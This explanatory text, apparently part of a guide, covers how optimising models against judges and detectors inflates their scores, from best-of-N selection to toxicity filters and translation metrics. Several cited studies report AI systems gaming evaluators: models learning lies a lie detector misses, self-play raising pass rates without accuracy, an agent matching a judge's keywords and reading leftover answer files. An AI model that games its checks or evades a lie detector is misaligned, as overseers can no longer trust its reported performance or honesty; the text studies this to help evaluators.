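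### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a judge scores 20 candidates, and each score is the candidate's real quality plus an independent error that averages zero for every candidate. The highest scorer's expected error is still above zero, because a candidate can reach the top through high quality, a positive error, or both.

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is error. When a candidate scores s points above average, quality and error each contribute s/2 to that lead on average, because neither varies more than the other. The other candidates' scores add no information about this candidate's quality, so the same split applies to the winner.

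If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates scores about 2.64 points above average, but its quality is only 1.32 points above average. This is still better than choosing at random, which would give no lead on average. The candidate with the highest quality would be about 1.87 points above average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normally distributed quality and error:

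> expected lead in quality = lead in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, a fifth of the winner's lead is error. If all the candidates are equally good, the whole lead is error. The winner's score is therefore least trustworthy when the candidates are close in quality.

Scoring the winning model again on new outputs removes the part of its lead that came from random noise, but not the part that came from a lasting error, such as a judge's preference for that model's style.

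Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates how far a leaderboard overstates its winner when N models are equally good and k judges each score every model once. Each judge's error has two parts: a lasting bias for or against the particular model, and noise that changes with every judgement. The expected overstatement is

> m × √( b² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] + e²/k )

where b is the standard deviation of the bias, e is the standard deviation of the noise, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' biases. The multiplier m is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 models.

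Arbuzov measures scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. With b = 0.5 and e = 1, a single judge overstates the score of the winner among 20 models by 2.09 log-odds, so a winner that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 89% of the time.

Ten judges with unrelated biases would reduce the overstatement to 0.66. If their biases had a correlation of 0.9, ten judges would reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more could not bring it below 0.89. As the number of judges, k, grows, the terms divided by k approach zero, leaving m × b × √ρ. This limit comes from the bias the judges share, so lowering it requires judges whose biases are smaller or less correlated.

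These values of b and e are assumptions, and most of the 2.09 comes from noise that a real leaderboard would average out over thousands of outputs. Even without that noise, one judge's lasting bias would overstate the winner by 0.93 log-odds, making a 50% model look like a 72% one.

### Counting any success in several tries

Safety testers often send a model the same harmful request many times and count a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose that none of the responses is harmful and that the judge wrongly flags each one with probability f. If its mistakes are independent, it passes all k responses with probability (1 − f)^k, so the probability of at least one false flag is

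> 1 − (1 − f)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a judge that has a 1% false-positive rate. After 50 tries per request, it would report success on 39.5% of requests, although the model never complied. The toxicity detector from earlier sections, with a 10% false-positive rate, would exceed that level after five tries. In practice, a judge often repeats its mistakes on similar responses, so the rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts.

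Extra tries also uncover real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three evaluation methods detected a success. With 100 responses per request, an AI judge detected a success on 50% of the requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a check for refusal phrases on 100%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. The model did comply with some requests when asked often enough, but the reported success rate depended on the detector.

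Selecting responses by the detector's score can also change how methods rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares methods of attacking models, including one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate by the usual measure but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that human labellers confirmed. This correction ignores harmful responses the judge missed, so the new ranking may also be wrong.

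### Keeping the best of several answers

In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. The benefit depends on how well the judge distinguishes better from worse answers to the *same* prompt, which the usual accuracy figures may not show.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given, even though GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough. The chosen answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

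Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. If a prompt is hard, both the judge and the reference give low scores to all four answers, which raises the correlation but doesn't help choose between them. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the pairs. Asking it directly which of two answers was better was much more effective. In an easier test with only two answers, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

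Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers gains little if the judge mostly produces ties, and if the judge has a consistent blind spot, it can favour answers that the judge wrongly passes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed the second problem with programming tasks. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. With a single program per problem, the share the model passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the real tests. When Zhou kept the program the model rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share passing the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

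Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a longer search against a judge prompt that ships with DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks in 12 rounds of eight solutions, and each new round started from the best two of the previous one. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which were not used in the search, measured whether the solutions were correct.

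One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In one run, 90 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, and in a second run 93 did. The winning solution merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge cited the line responsible as a reason for full marks. On a second task, reading durations written as text, 37 solutions in one run and 41 in the other had high scores but failed the hidden tests, although both runs ended with correct solutions. Sonnet solved the other two tasks from the first round onward, and neither showed a gap between scores and hidden test results.

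Gozel then tested a defence that Zhou had found effective, in which the judge writes its own answer first and accepts only candidates that match it. On the interval task, this cut the number of high-scoring failures to zero in both runs. On the duration task it raised the number to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong.

In separate checks of whether the judges could do the tasks themselves, Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the two clean runs may have been partly luck. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it every time, and as a judge with the original prompt it gave high scores to only 4 of 96 incorrect solutions. Four tasks are too few for a general rule about judges, but an evaluator can check for a few pence whether a judge can do the task it is supposed to mark.

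### What training does to the error rates

Training against a detector repeats this kind of selection many times, which makes outputs that score well more likely. Suppose training makes each of model A's replies that passes the toxicity detector four times as likely relative to the flagged replies, and changes nothing else.

| Model A | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 4.6% |
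| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 2.7% |
| Flagged rate | 17.0% | 4.9% |

Model A's rate of toxic replies has fallen by 54%, but its flagged rate has fallen by 71%. The flagged rate therefore overstates the improvement, whereas it would understate it if the detector's error rates had stayed constant. Toxic replies that the detector misses have become more common, as have harmless replies, so the detector now catches only half of the remaining toxic replies. If training removed all flagged replies, the flagged rate would be zero, but 2.4% of replies would still be toxic.

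This calculation assumes that A keeps choosing among the replies it already wrote. Training can also lead a model to write replies it rarely wrote before. In an earlier example, the detector caught 95% of blatant insults and 45% of veiled ones, and 70% of A's toxic replies were blatant. If training turned all the toxic replies into veiled insults, A would be as toxic as before, but its flagged rate would fall from 17% to 13.5%. Halving A's toxicity would have lowered the flagged rate by the same amount.

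In both examples the detector itself is unchanged and J is still positive, so premises 1 and 3 hold. Premise 2 fails because training changes the detector's error rates on A, which makes it unsafe to compare A with a model that had no such training.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These failures are cases of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it in 2018, and all four can affect a detector.

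The *regressional* form is the winner's overstatement, which occurs because choosing by an imperfect score also selects for errors in the score. The *extremal* form arises when strong optimisation produces unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks the goal. A detector that developers tested on ordinary replies may be far less accurate on replies that appear only after long training.

The *causal* form occurs when the score responds to something that accompanies quality but does not produce it. For example, careful legal explanations tend to use standard legal terms, but adding those terms to a careless explanation does not improve it. The *adversarial* form requires an agent whose goal conflicts with the measure's purpose. If users prefer a flattering lie to the truth, a model trained on both their preferences and a lie detector's score gets the most reward for flattering lies that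 the detector misses.

Scoring the winner again on new outputs can correct only the regressional form, because the same optimised model produces those outputs and the same detector scores them.

### How far optimisation helps

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers could optimise against a detector before the results got worse. Their detector was a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers use its scores as the reward in training. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

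They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the optimised model's outputs differ in probability from those of the starting model. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward followed two formulas:

> best-of-n selection: true reward = d × (α − β × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With both methods, the true reward first rises with distance and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. With best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

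If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the regressional form of Goodhart's law alone cannot explain the decline, because a higher score always means higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. True reward fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law contributed.

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and did not produce a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the maximum KL divergence from the starting model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

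> √( min(log M, K) )

The smaller of two limits caps the gain in true reward. The first comes from keeping the model close to its starting point, which restricts how strongly it can favour good answers and limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations of the true reward. The second comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M randomly drawn answers is expected to be at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Once K is well above log M, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log M.

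One experiment tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons used to train a reward model. It treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and trained smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each smaller model was used to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the highest true reward reached was recorded. A formula based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak, or 95–96% when added noise changed a third of the labels. A formula based on log M fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

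The new formula describes the height of the peak, and the earlier ones describe the rise before it and the fall after it. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers without training a language model, so their result still needs to be tested in real training.

### Self-play against a judge without reference answers

Zhou's main experiment shows how training changes a judge's error rates. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each question in a set of school mathematics problems, then judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely, a procedure called self-play. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low, so the training data included many wrong answers.

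After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8% over three runs. Accuracy, checked against the correct answers, went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In one of the runs, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but it accepted 91% of wrong answers after training, up from 65%, so J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The judge in this measurement was the original version of the model, so the change came entirely from the answers.

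In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same training method and data but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed the same. This is good evidence that the judge's reward, rather than training in general, caused the inflation.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it:

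| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |

Rewarding only answers that three judges from different families all accepted did not solve the problem. Accuracy stayed flat, and Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

The damage is limited when a model is usually right, because only wrong answers can receive undeserved passes. The pass rate can therefore exceed the accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, the models answered 76–88% of the questions correctly, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. Low accuracy did not always lead to inflation. When Gemma 3 12B took both roles, its pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and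 did not rise in the other two.

Having the judge solve each problem before comparing answers also worked well here. When that verdict was the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy stayed about the same. Qwen3 4B gets 93% of these problems right when it can reason through them, so it met the condition that Opus did not meet on Gozel's duration task.

### An agent that matched the judge's wording

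Developers can optimise against a judge without changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running a system for several months in which one AI model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI agent that reviewed contracts. The system kept the versions that scored best. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's.

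The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser inferred this from the scores and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a set text full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying problems in contracts, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

Other parts of the scoring failed too. In early runs, agents could read files left over from previous evaluations, including the expected answers, and scored 100% on a set of 47 contracts. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. A data error also marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. This raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

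Wahi's paper is a field report, not a controlled experiment. The pass rates come from single runs, and the test sets for grading explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact size of the jump to 80.0% is uncertain. The instructions are stronger evidence, because anyone reading them could see that the new text added keywords but no legal analysis.

### Training with a lie detector

Training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, obtained both outcomes from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, by changing the detector's threshold and the training method.

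The researchers built a set of 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and used 5% of them to train a detector that reads the model's internal activations. They then simulated people choosing between the two answers. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1, so the simulated people preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. This imitates a realistic problem in which users prefer a false answer unless something warns them that it is false.

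The detector's sensitivity had the largest effect under reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and training favoured those with the highest predicted reward. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when sensitivity was 95%, and in 93% when sensitivity was 57%. The change was abrupt, and most answers were deceptive below a sensitivity of roughly 70–75%.

The model lied because training had moved it towards lies that the detector missed. The detector's sensitivity on the new answers was far below the 57% measured on the old ones. If it had stayed at 57%, a lie would have earned 2 points 43% of the time and lost 1 point 57% of the time, an average of about 0.3, compared with 1 point for the truth. Lying has the higher average score only if the detector catches fewer than a third of the lies.

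Regularisation also mattered. Developers usually penalise KL divergence to keep the trained model close to its starting point, which here was fairly honest. When the detector's sensitivity was about 70%, a strong penalty brought the rate of deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the sensitivity was about 90%, the model stayed mostly honest and the penalty made much less difference. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty affected the true reward in the same way as stopping the training early. The penalty may have done no more than that here, since the model has to move some distance from its starting point before it produces lies that the detector misses.

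The third factor was how much the model could explore. Cundy and Gleave also trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the dataset's fixed pairs of answers. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities, and the strength of the penalty made no significant difference. DPO is not safe in itself, since Zhou also used it and saw severe inflation. Zhou's model wrote new answers in every round, so training could find and reinforce answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

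The detector could reach the sensitivity needed to produce an honest model. On the original answers, it caught about 68% of the lies with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% with one that wrongly flagged 1%. A developer who chose the stricter threshold to avoid false alarms could therefore have ended up with a deceptive model, when accepting ten times as many false alarms could have led to an honest one.

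Cundy and Gleave used simulated people, one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they are unsure whether the result holds for larger models. A more capable model may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. When they trained with a more accurate prediction of the reward, deception generally increased at a given detector sensitivity.

The honest and deceptive models both had low flagged rates at the threshold used in training, so those rates could not distinguish them. The detector's raw scores were more informative, because many of the deceptive model's answers scored below the threshold but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but also produced more false alarms.

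## Comparing an optimised model with one that was not optimised

Suppose the developer of model A trains it against the toxicity detector, while model B stays the same. A's flagged rate falls from 17% to 11%, below B's 14.2%. Training rewards A for toxic outputs that the detector misses as well as for outputs that aren't toxic, so the evaluator can't conclude from these rates alone that A is less toxic than B.

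### Two worlds behind one flagged rate

One possible explanation for these figures is that the detector's error rates on A have not changed. A's true rate is then (11% − 10%) / 0.7, or about 1.4%, and A is much less toxic than B. Another is that A is as toxic as before, but its toxic replies now take forms that the detector mostly misses. If sensitivity on A has fallen from 80% to 20%, the detector flags 20 toxic replies and 90 harmless ones in every 1,000, which is also 11%.

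| Model A, per 1,000 replies | Before training | Toxicity fell | Sensitivity fell | False-positive rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 100 | 14 | 100 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Toxic replies flagged | 80 | 11 | 20 | 64 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 90 | 99 | 90 | 46 |
| Flagged rate | 17% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

The last column covers the case where training also discourages harmless replies that set off the detector, such as careful discussions of slurs. If this halves the false-positive rate, a flagged rate of 11% means that 8% of A's replies are toxic, compared with 6% of B's. With sensitivity unchanged, any false-positive rate below 6.6% would leave A more toxic than B. If only sensitivity changed, it would have to fall much further, to below 27%, to have the same effect.

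Collecting more replies would only give a more precise estimate of the share flagged, which is 11%. Among the 890 replies that the detector passed, about 3 are toxic if toxicity fell, 80 if sensitivity fell and 16 if the false-positive rate fell. The detector gave all 890 the same label, so other evidence is needed to distinguish these three explanations, ideally human labels collected after the training.

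### What each kind of comparison supports

If neither developer used the detector, its error rates may still differ between the models because of length, style or capability. But optimisation hasn't shifted the errors in either model's favour, so a wide gap in flagged rates is usually good evidence of a real difference.

Even if both developers optimised against the detector to a similar degree, the advantage cancels only if training changed the detector's error rates equally for both models. Two models given the same training can exploit a detector to different extents. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with the same procedure. The reward came from an AI judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps, for four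 of the judges.

| Judge used in training | 0.5B model: accepted | 0.5B model: correct | 1.5B model: accepted | 1.5B model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

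With the three weaker judges, training almost eliminated the difference in acceptance between the two models, although the larger one still answered over 30 percentage points more of the problems correctly. Those judges' verdicts were therefore nearly useless for ranking the trained models. The 7B judge still ranked them correctly, with a gap of 20 points, but its acceptance of both had risen by more than 10 points with no gain in accuracy. A comparison between two optimised models can therefore rank them correctly and still greatly overstate how much either has improved.

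The most misleading comparison is between a model that was trained against the judge and one that was not. The Qwen 3B judge accepted 91% of the smaller model's answers after that model was trained against it, and 69% of the larger model's answers before training. Yet the smaller model was right 25% of the time and the larger one 61%. In a control run, Wang rewarded correct answers instead, and the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training procedure could therefore improve that model when the reward was sound. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then, so the judge can't be the only reason for its lack of progress.

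When only one model is optimised, the detector's bias is likely to favour that model, so a result against it is easier to interpret. Suppose training had lowered A's flagged rate only to 15%, still above B's 14.2%. If the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate on A are no higher than on B, A must be the more toxic model, because with B's error rates its flagged rate would be at least 15%. An optimised model that scores worse on the detector it was trained against is therefore probably worse on the real property too, but a better score needs confirmation from another source.

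### What people found after detoxification

Early research on reducing toxicity gives some idea of how often such wins are real. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. One removed training documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. Another generated up to four continuations of a prompt and used a separate classifier to choose one with a low toxicity score. A third steered the model's internal activations as it generated text.

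For 44% of harmless prompts, Perspective API rated at least one of the original model's 25 continuations toxic. Strictly filtering the training data and choosing among continuations together reduced this to 1%. Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. They oversampled high-scoring continuations and corrected for this when calculating averages. Average human ratings and Perspective scores mostly fell together from one method to the next, so the improvement was real and the detector ranked the methods roughly as people did.

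But most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as likely toxic after strong detoxification were false positives. The remaining flags are therefore weak evidence of toxicity. The high share of false positives doesn't by itself show that Perspective's error rates had changed, since 99 of A's 110 flags are also false in the scenario where only A's toxicity fell. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who lowered this model's flagged rate further could end up mainly removing harmless text about gay people.

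Welbl and colleagues also found a difference in Perspective's scores that human ratings did not support. They gave the filtered model tweets in African-American English and in the English more typical of white Americans. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the others. People gave the continuations in the two groups similar average toxicity ratings, 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 100 continuations rated per group, a small real difference could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of the one that Perspective's scores suggested.

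In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported a case in which a model with an advantage on the detector was still rated more toxic than its rival. Their method steers GPT-2 with two other models, one trained on comments that people had labelled toxic and the other on comments labelled harmless. They compared it with several alternatives, including a version of GPT-2 further trained on the 2% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. When each prompt was continued 25 times, Perspective found at least one toxic continuation for 36% of prompts with this version, against about 13% with the new method. In comparisons with each alternative, human raters also judged the new method less toxic more often than the reverse. The new method also had some advantage on Perspective, because its labelled comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective.

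Later work confirmed some gains and showed that others weren't real. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes AURA, a method that acts on a model's neurons. The paper's classifier gave toxicity scores that were highly correlated with Perspective's, so the researchers also asked people to compare continuations written with and without AURA. For Mistral 7B, people judged the AURA version less toxic 37% of the time and the original less toxic 12% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining 51%. This is good evidence that AURA reduced toxicity, but it doesn't show that the reduction was as large as the classifier's scores indicated.

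Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that low scores can also result from damage to the model. They edited models' parameters with a technique called DINM to stop the models complying with harmful requests, then tested them on 50 requests. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing except repeated words, which the safety classifier counted as safe. Only Qwen2 7B became safer without noticeable repetition.

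The classifier was arguably right, since a reply that repeats one word is not harmful. The true rate of unsafe replies had fallen, but only because the models had stopped working, so a human check of the safety labels alone could miss the problem. Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures, and chose their editing settings by that total. Vectara reports refusals separately for a similar reason.

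### Optimisation that nobody intended

A developer can optimise a model for a detector without running the detector. For example, if the detector is an AI judge and the training data came from a related model, the trained model may learn patterns that the judge scores highly. An evaluator could then wrongly assume that neither model in a comparison was optimised.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. They compared these "student" models in pairs, using the same three large models as judges. For each pair, they calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate over both teachers. For example, if each student had a win rate of 62% with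 its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the average would be 50% and the excess 24%.

The excess averaged 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini over two benchmarks. It was 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, but about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. So a shared origin doesn't always create a bias, or the two judges may reward such similar habits that this measure can't detect one. Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students showed that the link between teacher and judge can be less direct:

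| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The size of the bias also depended on how the student was trained. Training it to imitate the teacher's answers produced the 23.6% excess, while using the teacher only to choose between pairs of the student's own answers produced a 5.2% excess. When the teacher's answers were mixed with other data, the bias fell roughly in proportion to their share of the mix, with no clear safe level.

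Surface habits seem to account for much of the preference. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style cut the excess for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, while a small classifier trained for the task identified the student 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a model is therefore a poor test for this bias.

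These experiments compare judges with one another, but Li and colleagues also found the bias when they compared GPT-4's choices with human labels. They collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model they class as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it.

### Tuning and testing on the same translation metric

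Machine translation researchers have long used automatic metrics to score translations, and now also use them to improve the systems they score. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied the resulting problem, which they call *metric interference*, in two settings. In one, a metric selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million for a small model, Gemma 2B. In the other, a translation model called Tower wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence and a metric chose the final one.

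Using a metric to select training data distorted its scores relatively little. In English-to-Chinese translation, each of the three metrics used as filters gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But most of the other metrics also scored the filtered models above one trained on random data, so the improvement was probably real, although it was unclear which filter was best. Using a metric to choose the final translation distorted its scores more, because the metric directly selected the text it would later score.

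| English to Chinese | Tower without selection | COMET chooses | BLEURT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT are neural networks, while chrF and BLEU measure how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation. Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. According to earlier research that Pombal and colleagues cite, a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT fell slightly, and both overlap measures fell by several points. The same thing happened with an AI judge, Prometheus 2. Using it to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised its average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while the translation metrics fell.

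The overlap measures can penalise good translations that use different words, so the drop in their scores doesn't prove that quality declined. Human scores are better evidence. In a 2024 translation competition, automatic metrics ranked a version of Tower that used COMET to choose its output first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

The usual remedy is to score the system with a different metric, and Pombal and colleagues tested whether this works. They took every pair of competing systems that included the optimised version of Tower and measured how closely each metric agreed with people on which system was better and with what confidence, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

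| Metric | All pairs with Tower | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, used to optimise Tower | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

No other single metric did better than COMET, even though COMET had been used in training. The other neural metrics were trained on similar data and often make similar mistakes. chrF works differently, but it was much less accurate. A replacement therefore has to be both accurate on the models being compared and independent of the metric used in training.

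Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, shown in the last row. It learns to predict COMET's score for a translation from the scores of several other metrics, using translations from a system that COMET did not influence. It then predicts the score COMET "should" have given the optimised system. MintAdjust needs no human labels, but it shows almost no gain over COMET on all pairs and only a small one on the strong systems. One variant reached 0.866 on all pairs, but it was the best of 18 that the researchers tried, so that figure is probably too high. To use the correction, the evaluator must also know which metric the developer used.

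### What a held-out detector adds

A held-out detector is one that nobody used to select, tune or train the models. Suppose that, before A's training, a held-out toxicity detector has the same error rates as the first detector, so it also flags 17% of A's replies and 14.2% of B's. If A's toxicity really fell to 1.4% after training, the held-out detector would also flag 11% of A's replies. If A only learned to evade the first detector, the held-out detector would still flag 17%, provided it catches the new kind of toxic reply as well as the old. A result of 17% would therefore be strong evidence that the improvement was false.

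A fall to 11% would be harder to interpret, because the two detectors may share the blind spot that A learned to exploit. They need not share all of it. If A's true rate stayed at 10% and the held-out detector's sensitivity on A fell only to 50%, that detector would flag 14% of A's replies and still rank A just ahead of B.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed both outcomes in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers. They then trained other models to score well with the small judges, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models eventually earned almost perfect marks from them but falling marks from gpt-oss-120b, which showed that the gains were false.

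When the small judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, both sets of marks rose. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to write text that misled the judges instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about this pattern did not solve the problem.

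A third judge, GPT-4.1, made the same mistake. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored the Llama model at 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and was comparing pairs of answers to different prompts, so it would have seemed a suitable held-out judge. Two other models trained in the same way scored much lower on the benchmark, which is further evidence that equal optimisation doesn't produce equal error.

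The resemblance between the small judges and gpt-oss-120b was part of the cause. When Liu and colleagues trained the small judges without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the larger judge's scores again showed that the gains were false. But GPT-4.1's mistake shows that avoiding models directly related to a judge is not always enough.

How well an exploit transfers to other judges may also depend on the judge the model learned it from. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and measured how many it accepted beyond its usual rate. The increase, as a share of the wrong answers it would normally have caught, was 5% or less for answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge and between 7% and 36% for answers that had fooled the two stronger ones. However, some of the answers for the strongest judge were actually correct and had been misread by the scoring program. The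 difference may be because a weak judge has faults that other judges don't share, while answers that fool a strong judge are more generally convincing. If so, a held-out judge would be least useful when the training judge is good, but the evidence comes from one task and small models.

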